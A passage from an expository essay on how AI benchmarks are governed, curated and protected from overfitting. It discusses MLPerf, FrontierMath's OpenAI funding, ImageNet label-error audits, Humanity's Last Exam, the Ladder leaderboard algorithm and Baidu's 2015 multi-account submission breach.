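The rules also favour firms with the resources to enter every test. Entrants choose which tests to take, so a missing result may mean a slow system or just a small engineering team. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia was the only firm with results on every Training test in the November 2026 round. This is Nvidia's own announcement, but readers can check it against the published results. Winning every test is less impressive when some tests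 have few other entrants. Reporting on an earlier round, The Decoder noted that AMD's comparisons with Nvidia held only for the models and settings AMD had chosen to submit, and that Nvidia's results with 288 chips had no AMD counterpart.

The largest competitors also help write the tests. The Decoder reports that Nvidia said it was driving the definition of MLPerf Endpoints, while AMD says it helped define the workloads and rules from the first day. Involving both companies is better than involving only one. Buyers can join an advisory council for Endpoints, but this gives them less influence than a vote would. There is no good evidence that these arrangements have produced false results. Nvidia's lead could easily be real, and IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* describes a round in which Nvidia's chips dominated while AMD's newest chip matched Nvidia's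 previous generation on a popular test. Bias is more likely in what the tests leave out, such as the performance of cheap or old machines that no member is trying to sell.

### How well do stewards look after their benchmarks?

Most benchmarks have nothing like MLPerf's budget or rulebook. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) made the broadest attempt to grade benchmark upkeep. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, and divided a benchmark's life into five stages: design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. They wrote 46 criteria for the first four stages but left retirement unscored because it can't be assessed while people are still using the benchmark.

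The team scored 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for large general-purpose models. At least two of the researchers examined each benchmark and agreed on the scores. A benchmark got 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning the issue without dealing with it, and 0 for neither mentioning nor dealing with it. The team regarded an average of 10 as reasonably good.

| Stage | Average score out of 15 |
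|---|---|
| Design | 10.7 |
| Implementation | 6.1 |
| Documentation | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 9.7 |

Implementation was the weakest stage. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the results in the original paper, and four more had a script that reproduced only some of those results. The reported results for fourteen included neither repeated runs nor any measure of statistical uncertainty. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects on which nearly every developer reported results at the time, had the lowest overall score, 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0, and developers routinely reported results on the two side by side without mentioning the difference in quality.

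The maintenance average of 9.7 is based on only three of the 46 criteria: whether somebody has checked within the last year that the code works, whether users have a feedback channel, and whether the benchmark lists a contact person. A steward who replies to every report but never corrects a label could get full marks. All the criteria also count equally, so a benchmark can make up for a missing contact person with well-commented code.

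*Beyond the Leaderboard*, the review of 56 medical benchmarks mentioned earlier, checked whether anyone had accepted long-term responsibility for each benchmark and found that most had no clear maintenance plan. It also found that 22 of the 56 did not state a licence, which leaves a hospital or company unsure whether it may use the test. A language model first scored each benchmark from its paper and documentation, and three researchers then reviewed and adjusted the scores. They looked only at public material, so they, like a user, would have missed a maintainer who fixes errors without having published a plan.

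The two studies are compatible. Reuel and colleagues gave priority to commonly used benchmarks, which are the most likely to have somebody answering questions. The medical benchmarks are more specialised, and many probably have few users to complain. Together, the studies suggest that basic contact arrangements are fairly common among well-known benchmarks, but that commitments to future upkeep are rare, at least in medicine.

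### FrontierMath and the funder who owned the questions

A company that wants a benchmark can pay for it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies progress in AI. The public learned this only around December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score among the headline results.

A contractor for Epoch AI then complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark without knowing about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in the discussion (*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*) and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions but had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train on them. One commenter advised Epoch AI to get the agreement in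 writing. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI denied having trained on the problems or used them to guide the model's development.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* stated in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI was keeping for independent checks. Epoch AI defended the arrangement by saying that a test of this size takes substantial resources and that it had approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI.

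The defence is partly reasonable. Professional mathematicians cost money, and a benchmark whose funder has a conflict of interest may still be better than no benchmark. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a promise not to train on the problems rules out only the most obvious misuse. A company that has the questions and answers can also test ten versions of a model and release the one that scores best, or notice that its models are weak in number theory and buy more training data on it. Competitors without the problems can do neither, so their scores are not strictly comparable even if everyone is honest.

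A holdout set is the right kind of remedy, but 50 problems is a small one. Suppose a model solves a share *p* of the problems, that *n*₁ problems are hidden from the company and *n*₂ are not, and that the two sets are equally difficult. The gap between its two scores will vary by chance with a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

With *p* = 0.25, *n*₁ = 50 and *n*₂ = 250, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 6.7 percentage points, so chance alone would often produce a gap of ten points, and a gap of more than 13 about one time in 20. The holdout would reveal that a company had memorised the answers, but it could easily miss that access had raised a company's score from 20% to 30%. Epoch AI had not finished the holdout in January 2025, so it could not yet be used to detect either.

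Secrecy made the dispute worse than the funding alone would have. Epoch AI was responsible for the benchmark, but it had signed an agreement not to tell users something they needed to know. If it had named its funder and the terms of access when it released the benchmark, readers could have discounted OpenAI's score and trusted the others. The mathematicians could also have decided whether to contribute.

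### When the host withdraws

A benchmark can also lose the organisation that hosts it. Two of the best-known public records of model performance, Papers with Code and the Open LLM Leaderboard, closed in 2025. Papers with Code, Meta's website, supplied the data for several of the studies of benchmark use described above. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran openly available language models through the same tests and ranked them on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

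Papers with Code mostly pointed to data that other people stored, so researchers could still get the tests after it closed. But they lost a shared place to record new scores, and anyone studying which benchmarks are gaining or losing users has to find data elsewhere. They also lost some warnings about datasets. Longjohn and colleagues show the site's page for the TinyImages collection, which carried a notice that the makers had retracted it because of offensive content and that nobody should use it. Copies of a dataset can easily remain available after a notice like that disappears.

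Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard but didn't own most of its tests. It supplied the computing power and a consistent procedure, which a small team of model builders could not easily replace. After the leaderboard stopped, a team could still download the tests and score its own model, but readers would have to trust that it had used the same prompts and settings as everyone else.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* recommends that benchmarks find institutional hosts with explicit, long-term commitments of money and technical help. Explicit commitments matter because a company can own a popular site without owing its users anything. Papers with Code closed even though one of the richest companies in the world was behind it. In a useful commitment, the host would state how long it will keep the service running and how much notice it will give before stopping. The host should also let somebody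 else keep a full copy, with permission to take over.

### What "community-maintained" should mean

Stewards like to describe their benchmarks as community efforts, and the description costs nothing. A benchmark deserves the label "community-maintained" if it meets three conditions that an outsider can check:

1. **Outside contributors.** People who were not on the founding team have changed the test itself, and the record of changes names them. Submitting a model to be scored doesn't count.
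2. **A written change procedure.** A public document explains how to propose a change and who decides.
3. **Survival.** The benchmark has continued to receive corrections after its founders gave up control.

A new benchmark can't have met the third condition yet, and "open to contributions" would be a fair description of it until it does.

Many outside mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath, but as of January 2025, Epoch AI and its contract with OpenAI determined what happened to those problems. Papers with Code let its users add and edit entries, but it still depended on its owner, which closed it.

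MLPerf clearly meets the first two conditions, although most of its community pays to belong. It has also survived the loss of members. One notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, records nine organisations leaving MLCommons, including STMicroelectronics and Inspur. However, David Kanter, a co-founder of MLCommons, was still head of MLPerf in June 2026. MLPerf could probably carry on under someone else because it has written rules and income from fees, but this hasn't been tested.

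The UCI repository has outlasted its founder by decades and accepts data from anyone, but its individual datasets aren't necessarily maintained by the community. One dataset, from 1994, describes customers of a German bank, and the task is to predict which of them are bad credit risks. Longjohn and colleagues report that its documentation had errors in the codes for eight variables, so anyone who relied on it would mistake renters for homeowners. A researcher named Groemping found the papers describing the original data, worked out the correct codes, and donated a corrected version in 2019. The repository added it as a separate dataset under a new name, and the faulty one remained in wide use.

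## Choosing the test items and checking the answers

Groemping's correction of the German credit data, 25 years after the data were released, was a late round of curation. Curators have to deal with three faults, and fixing one may not fix the others.

An item has a wrong answer key if its official answer is false. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "Saharan horned viper". In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and identified the snake as a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same, so correcting the label repairs the item.

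An item is ambiguous, and so unfair, if a competent person could give a different answer that is equally correct. ImageNet has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and even someone who studies a photograph carefully can't tell which one the organisers chose. The steward has to accept both answers or drop the item.

An item can also be accurate and clear but fail to measure the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would handle large numbers. The steward then needs other items or a more modest claim, because checking the answers again would not help.

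### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet's makers began with words and looked for pictures to match. Russakovsky and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The team took a category from WordNet, such as "whippet", with its synonyms and definition.
2. They entered the synonyms into several image search engines. An engine would return at most about a thousand pictures per query, so they added words from the parent category ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.
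3. They showed the pictures to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, along with the definition and a Wikipedia link. The workers marked every picture that contained the object, even if it was partly hidden or had other things around it.
4. At least ten workers voted on a first sample from each category. An algorithm used these votes to work out how much agreement the category needed. Burmese cats might need five votes per picture, and cats in general far fewer.
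5. Workers voted on each remaining picture until the algorithm was confident enough to accept or reject it. Accepted pictures took the category as their label.

The workers were asked only whether a picture contained a particular object. If a picture showed a hammer, a screwdriver and a power drill, a worker asked about a hammer would correctly say yes, and "hammer" would become its only official label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) distinguishes this validation of a proposed label from classification, in which a person picks out all the labels that apply. A worker who sees only one suggestion may also accept a label that is close but wrong. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues found a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill".

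The organisers checked 1,500 test photographs by hand, found five errors, and estimated that 0.3% of labels were wrong. They probably asked the same narrow question as the workers, and most ImageNet labels pass that test easily.

### What later audits found

Auditors have mostly worked on the 50,000 validation photographs, because the organisers keep the test labels hidden and researchers commonly report validation scores instead. Beyer and colleagues, at Google Brain and DeepMind, collected label suggestions from six image models. Where all six agreed with the official label, the team kept it without further review. They sent the other 24,889 photographs to five crowd workers each, who judged up to eight possible labels side by side. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The team dropped the remaining 3,163, which had no label. The method would have missed any error that all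 six models had learned.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag labels that conflicted with a model's confident predictions. It flagged 5,440 ImageNet photographs. Five workers looked at each one, and the team counted 2,916 as errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. They checked nine other datasets in a similar way and estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, with rates from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles.

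The algorithm missed most of the photographs with label problems. Experts reviewed a sample of 1,934 photographs and found label problems in 41.4% of the flagged ones and 16.0% of the unflagged ones, which implies a rate close to 20% for the whole set. This rate includes photographs for which the official label was right but another label was also right. Excluding those, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of the labels were wrong.

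Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators in-house to draw a box around every readily visible object from the 1,000 categories. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that showed nothing from any category. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category.

| Check | Photographs examined | What counted as a fault | Share faulty |
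|---|---|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues | 1,500 | An annotation error | 0.3% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 of 50,000 | No label survived the vote | 6.3% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers | 5,440 of 50,000 | Official label not confirmed as the only right one | 5.8% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, experts | 1,934 | The same | About 20% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | Official label not among the visible objects | About 12% |

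Much of the spread comes from how each team treated pictures with several objects. Counting only official labels that are wrong, the two most careful checks found error rates of about 9% and 12%, at least thirty times the organisers' estimate. The training labels have had less scrutiny. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that Beyer's team checked them using only a model, whose predictions agreed with about 90% of the labels.

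A team that included several of ImageNet's creators made a more drastic change to the full collection. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Yang, Qinami and colleagues reviewed its 2,832 categories for people. They judged 1,593 of them offensive or sensitive, including slurs and labels for religion or sexual orientation, and began removing them along with about 600,000 pictures. Only 158 of the remaining categories were easy to picture. Many of the others couldn't be fixed by relabelling, because a photograph can't show that somebody is, for example, a philanthropist. The removals did not change anyone's ranking in the ImageNet challenge, because only three of its 1,000 categories are for people (baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver).

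### How wrong labels cap scores and reward copying

Suppose a share *e* of the test items have a wrong answer key. A model gets a share *a* of the sound items right, and on the faulty items it gives the official wrong answer a share *r* of the time. Then:

score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *er*

If 12% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 88%, because it gets every correctly labeled item right and repeats none of the label errors. A model that gets 95% of the correctly labeled items right and repeats half of the errors scores 89.6%, so it ranks above the perfect model.

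In Volkov and colleagues' ImageNet data, 48,114 photographs show at least one valid category, and annotators rejected the official label for 4,150 of them. A model that always named a category actually in the photograph could therefore match the official label at most 91.4% of the time. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, matches the official label 91.3% of the time, but it is wrong on 8.6% of the photographs according to the annotators' labels.

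The published subtotals show that EVA-02 must have been copying labels. It gave about 42,570 right answers on images whose official label was acceptable, but its score required about 43,940 matches with the official labels. The other 1,370 or so must be matches with labels that the annotators rejected, so EVA-02 repeated at least a third of the 4,150 rejected labels. Some of these may be right after all, since the annotators were not wildlife specialists, but a model with no knowledge of the labels would be unlikely to match so many.

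Models can exploit ambiguous items in the same way. More than three-quarters of the photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time. Two of the best networks matched it 71.1% of the time. They had evidently learned to pick the object named in the original search, which improves ImageNet scores but has very little other use.

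### Did the corrections change the rankings?

Label errors affected models' rankings less than their scores. When Northcutt and colleagues removed the errors they had found, the order of the 34 image models they compared was largely unchanged. On the 1,428 photographs for which the workers had agreed on a different label, however, the order nearly reversed. NASNet, the best model by the original labels, fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and the small network ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

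That reversal is less alarming than it looks, because the team had used ResNet-50 to flag the photographs and counted a correction only if the workers accepted the label the model suggested. ResNet-50 was therefore almost certain to do well on them, and it rose from 20th to second. ResNet-18 has a similar design and probably benefited too. Northcutt and colleagues also estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if such photographs made up about 9% of the test instead of 2.9%, but this estimate depends on the same selected photographs.

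Beyer and colleagues found that recent gains were smaller when measured with better labels. Each extra point on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 of a point on the new ones among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

Volkov and colleagues tested ten models. The two best and three worst kept their places, while the five in the middle, which had been within 2.2 points of each other, changed order. Scores rose by five or six points for general-purpose models that handle both text and images, such as GPT-5.4, but by at most 1.2 points for networks trained on ImageNet's labels. Some of this difference may come from the audit, since its scoring accepts any valid label and the annotators could see suggestions from models that link images with text. But we would also expect general-purpose models to gain more if the old labels favoured models that had learned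 the labels' mistakes.

The errors also spread to other tests. Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least 436 of the 10,000 photographs in ImageNetV2, a later test set that copied the original procedure, have wrong labels. They counted the photographs on which two dissimilar models agreed with each other but not with the official label, then subtracted the number expected to be model errors, given how often such a pair is wrong on ImageNet. This method is reasonable for ImageNetV2 but weaker for ImageNet-A, whose makers chose photographs that fool models, because two models may well be fooled in the same way.

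### Do language-model benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Bean and colleagues made the largest attempt to answer this. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language conferences. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "language model" or "LLM", which narrowed the set to 2,189. Screening for relevance with a language model reduced it to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper, covering how it defined the ability in question, where its items came from, how it scored the answers, and what evidence it gave for its claims.

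| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability being measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reused items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Used LLM-generated items | 31.2% |
| Chose items only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Reported statistical tests or uncertainty | 16.0% |

Of the papers that gave a definition, 47.8% defined a contested concept, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

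The team makes eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability precisely and say what the definition leaves out.
2. Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Sample items so that they represent the whole task.
4. State the limitations of any reused data.
5. Test for contamination and hold some items back.
6. Report uncertainty when comparing models.
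7. Study the mistakes that models make.
8. Explain why the score supports the claim.

They tried these out on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. They judged it generally valid for school mathematics, since its makers had written new problems and tested them on people. But it had no hidden items, and models do markedly worse on similar, newly written questions, which suggests contamination. The makers also described it as a probe of "informal reasoning", but a good score is much weaker evidence of that than of skill at school mathematics.

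The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), a press release from the institution that led the review, concludes that many tests lack scientific rigour. The review supports this conclusion about what papers report, but it can't show how many benchmarks give misleading scores, because a paper that omits its reasoning may still have good items, and careful definitions don't guarantee them. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out tests that companies publish outside conferences, which may be better or worse. The most damaging finding is that only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, because this omission is easy to verify and there is seldom a good excuse for it.

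### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from specialists. In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions using human reviewers and AI. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

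In a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, the benchmark's makers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. With a single reviewer per question, the rate was 25%. They acknowledge that the original reviewers had at most five minutes to check an answer. They had also run a bug bounty, inviting the public to report faulty questions, and they now plan HLE-Rolling, a version of the benchmark that will keep changing.

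The two sides are closer than they appear from their estimates of 29% and 18%. Part of the gap probably comes from how many people reviewed each question, and experts can disagree with an answer that is correct. Checking answers against the literature, as FutureHouse did, is fair, but the literature may support both sides of a disputed question. Even the lower estimate is serious, because if 18% of the answers are wrong, a perfect model would score 82% in these subjects. If 29% are wrong, it would score 71%.

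The makers kept questions that leading models had failed, which probably made errors more common, because a model will nearly always "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose that 3% of the submitted questions have wrong answers, and that models solve 85% of the sound ones. The filter keeps all the faulty questions but only 15% of the sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 3% to 17%. Any benchmark that selects for difficulty this way needs more checking than an ordinary one. Other hard tests have also needed repairs, including FrontierMath and the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

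### Is expert checking worth the cost?

Northcutt's experts spent 67 seconds on each photograph, compared with five seconds for the crowd workers. Having two experts check all 50,000 photographs at that rate would take about 1,860 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Checking only the flagged photographs would take about 200 hours but, by the experts' figures, would miss three-quarters of the faulty ones. A hard chemistry question takes far longer to check than a photograph, and few people are qualified to do it.

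The case for large, cheap tests is that errors lower every model's score by about the same amount and leave the order intact. This is often true. If model A leads model B by Δ on the sound items, B can overtake it only by repeating the official errors more often, and the difference in *r* has to exceed

Δ(1 − *e*)/*e*

If 12% of the labels are wrong, model A's one-point lead over model B on the correctly labelled items disappears from the overall score when B gives the wrong labels as answers 7.3 percentage points more often than A. Erasing a ten-point lead, like the Toronto network's in 2012, would take a difference of 73 points, which is hardly credible. The 34 models in Northcutt's comparison had all learned from the same training labels, so they probably repeated similar errors, and their ranking stayed the same when the test labels were corrected.

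The argument fails when the leading models have similar scores but different training data. EVA-02 repeats at least a third of the rejected labels. A rival not trained on ImageNet's labels might repeat very few, and could then score below EVA-02 despite being up to three points better on the photographs with sound labels. A larger test would not solve this. With 50,000 photographs, chance moves a 90% score by only about 0.13 points, and adding more photographs with the same kind of label would not reduce the bias.

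Expert checking is therefore worth paying for once the best scores approach the ceiling, or when people want to know how good a model is, not just whether it beats another. It is less urgent for a new test on which models' scores are far apart. Scores on a small vetted set are also noisier, since chance moves a score near 50% by about 2.2 points on 500 questions, compared with 1.0 on 2,500. A sensible compromise is to keep the large test for broad comparisons and thoroughly check a random sample of it, which also gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate in the rest.

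One round of checking is unlikely to be enough. Volkov and colleagues expected to write their guidelines in advance, but had to revise them repeatedly as annotators asked whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror is a face. In an earlier case study on difficult photographs, the team's trained annotators rechecked cases where GPT-4o's label differed from theirs. In about half of these, they either admitted a mistake or added the model's label to their own. In the other half, they correctly kept their original answer. The team is now making a second pass with model suggestions available, and anyone can propose further corrections through its online viewer.

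## Who may use the test set, and how often

A test set with perfect labels can still mislead people who use it too often. Each time a steward scores a model and reports the result, the model's builders learn a little about the hidden answers. If they use what they learn to choose their next model, later scores may rise only because the models suit those particular items. This is overfitting to the test set. It can happen even if nobody ever sees an answer, unlike the contamination that damaged the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Stewards limit it by deciding who may submit, how often, and how much the server tells them. (Stewards of jailbreak suites may also withhold their prompts for a different reason, to avoid helping attackers.)

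### Scoring models chosen in advance

Suppose a steward scores *k* models on *n* test items, and the builders finished every model before anyone ran the test. A model's true accuracy is its accuracy on the endless supply of similar items from which the steward drew the test at random. Its score will differ from this by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that the chance of one score being wrong by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²*n*). The chance that at least one of the *k* scores is that wrong is at most *k* times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives:

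ε = √(ln(2*k*/0.05) / (2*n*))

With 95% confidence, all *k* scores lie within ε of the truth. The table gives ε in percentage points.

| Test items | 1 model | 1,000 models | 1,000,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 23.0 | 29.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The number of models has little effect on precision because the formula contains only its logarithm. With 10,000 items, a steward who scores a million models instead of a thousand loses less than one point of precision. The number of items matters more, since 100 items are too few to measure even one model well.

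### Choosing each model after seeing earlier scores

The formula assumes that nobody chose a model because of its results on the same items, but researchers do this all the time. They test a model, look at the score, change something and test again. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how badly the guarantee can then fail. The test consists of yes/no questions, and the attacker knows nothing about the subject:

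1. The attacker fills in 1,000 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every question.
2. The attacker submits them all and notes the scores.
3. The attacker throws away every sheet that scored below 50%.
4. For each question, the attacker gives the answer that most of the remaining sheets give.

With 4,000 questions, the remaining sheets are right about 50.6% of the time on average, by luck. The majority vote combines these small advantages, and the final sheet scores about 61%. Its true accuracy on new questions is still 50%, because its answers come from coin tosses. If the attacker had fixed 1,000 sheets in advance, the formula would have limited the error to 3.6 points.

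The false gain from this attack grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt simulated it on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them for a public leaderboard that worked like Kaggle's. The final entry's public score was heavily inflated, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%. Kaggle rounded its published scores to the nearest 0.00001, far too fine to hide the information used in the attack.

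Hardt and Recht show that no other strategy can do much worse damage. Suppose a researcher follows a fixed rule for deciding what to submit next. A test of *n* items has only *n* + 1 possible scores, so the rule can lead to at most *n* + 1 different second models, (*n* + 1)² different third models, and so on. All the models that the researcher might submit in *k* rounds number roughly (*n* + 1)^*k* at most. The earlier formula applies to this whole collection, because the collection doesn't depend on the hidden answers. But the logarithm of (*n* + 1)^*k* is *k* ln(*n* + 1), so the possible error now grows with the square root of *k* itself:

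error ≤ order of √(*k* ln(*n* + 1) / *n*)

Ignoring the logarithm and constant factors, 1,000 submissions to a test of 100,000 items could therefore produce an error on the order of ten points, compared with 0.7 points for models fixed in advance.

### The Ladder algorithm

A steward can respond by limiting submissions. Blum and Hardt's alternative is to let teams submit as often as they like but tell them less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works with error rates, so lower is better:

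1. The steward chooses a margin, such as one percentage point.
2. A team submits its predictions, and the server calculates their error rate on the hidden labels.
3. If the error is lower than the team's best published error by more than the margin, the server publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. This becomes the team's new best.
4. Otherwise, the server shows the old best again.

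Suppose a team's best displayed error is 20% and the margin is one point. If the team submits a model with an error of 19.4%, the server still shows 20%. A model with an error of 18.7% beats 20% by more than the margin, so the server shows 19%. A later model with an error of 18.2% doesn't change the score, but one with an error of 17.6% lowers it to 18%.

The algorithm works because an error rate can fall by a full percentage point only about a hundred times. However many models a team submits, only about a hundred of the answers can give it any information beyond the fact that an attempt failed. The coin-tossing attack therefore gains very little, because each record set by a random sheet makes another record less likely, and the attacker collects only a few useful sheets.

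Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the published best score is almost certainly within the order of (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) of the best true score so far. This guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With *n* = 100,000 items and *k* = 1,000 submissions, it allows an error of roughly eight points even with the best margin, though a million submissions would raise this only to about nine. No method can get the error below the order of √(ln *k*/*n*). In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) closed part of the gap with a randomised version whose error shrinks as 1/*n*^0.4 instead of 1/*n*^(1/3).

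A fixed margin is awkward in a real contest, because a one-point gain may be small at the start and huge near the end. Blum and Hardt also designed a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically. It compares a new entry with the team's previous best, item by item, and publishes the new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference. They ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, and the top ten was nearly the same as Kaggle's, with a few neighbouring entries swapped. That contest had little overfitting, so the trial shows that the Ladder does no harm when entrants behave normally. The evidence that it stops an attacker comes from the simulations and the proof.

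The drawback of the Ladder is that teams get no credit for small improvements, so researchers who make a model half a point better may not find out. The contest data suggest that they often lose little. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Blum and Hardt could distinguish the leading entry from only two of the next nine.

If each team has its own Ladder, the algorithm also relies on each team having only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, so the steward would need 30 times as many items if someone had 30 accounts.

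### The ImageNet breach of 2015

The ImageNet organisers relied on a limit of two submissions a week. On 19 May 2015 they announced that an unnamed group had got around the limit by creating several accounts (ImageNet, 2015). A second notice on 2 June gave details and identified the group as a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu (ImageNet, 2015).

Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the Baidu team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions. The submission limit allowed about 48 in that time. The team made more than 40 in five days in March. The organisers noticed the pattern on 14 May and contacted the team three days later. On 22 May, after consulting senior researchers, they told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's. They also asked it not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. The request covered the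 other ImageNet tasks because the tasks shared some of their data.

The Baidu team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to its paper. According to AIwire (2015), the company found in an internal inquiry that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and it dismissed a senior scientist.

According to the organisers, the extra submissions could have helped the team by letting it pick the best of many nearly identical models and use the test results to decide which ideas to pursue. The Register (2015) gives Baidu's claimed error as 4.58%, which was 0.22 points lower than Google's 4.8% and 0.36 points lower than Microsoft's 4.94%. ImageNet's test set had 100,000 images, and at that size chance moves a score like this by about 0.07 points. If a team submits 200 equally good models whose chance errors are independent, the best will look about 0.18 points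 better than it really is.

The true gain from picking the best model was probably smaller, since versions of one system make mostly the same mistakes. The second advantage is impossible to calculate without knowing what the team changed in response to its scores. Baidu had almost certainly built one of the best systems in the world, but its claim to have the best one depended on a lead about as large as the advantage its extra submissions might have given it.

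The breach also showed that a limit of two submissions a week restrains a team only if the server can link the team's accounts. The organisers took more than five months to notice that 30 accounts belonged to the same team. Their sanction was only a request, though they made it publicly. ImageNet still limits users of its server to two submissions a week.

### Did years of reuse spoil ImageNet?

The theory describes only the worst case. To find out what had happened after years of heavy use of ImageNet, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, the ImageNetV2 set mentioned earlier. They took pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site ImageNet had used, and considered only those uploaded in about the same period. They gave workers hired on Mechanical Turk the original instructions. They also built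 a new 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. They took these images from TinyImages, the collection CIFAR-10 had drawn on, and two of the researchers labelled them themselves.

Every model did worse on the new photographs. ImageNet accuracy, counting only a model's first answer, fell by 11 to 14 points. On CIFAR-10 the drop was 3 to 15 points. But the order of the models hardly changed:

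| ImageNet model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. With 10,000 new photographs, chance in drawing them could account for only about one point. Overfitting to the old test could account for another part. The rest would come from a difference between the two collections, such as the new photographs being harder.

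To separate overfitting from difficulty, they looked at how the drop varied between models. Newer models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, because their builders could draw on years of published scores. If overfitting were the main cause, the newer models should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. Across all the ImageNet models, the new accuracy was close to

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

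in percentage points, so each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. AlexNet, the Toronto network that won in 2012, lost 12.5 points, even though its builders had finished before most of the reuse took place. PNASNet, the best model on the old test, lost 10.7.

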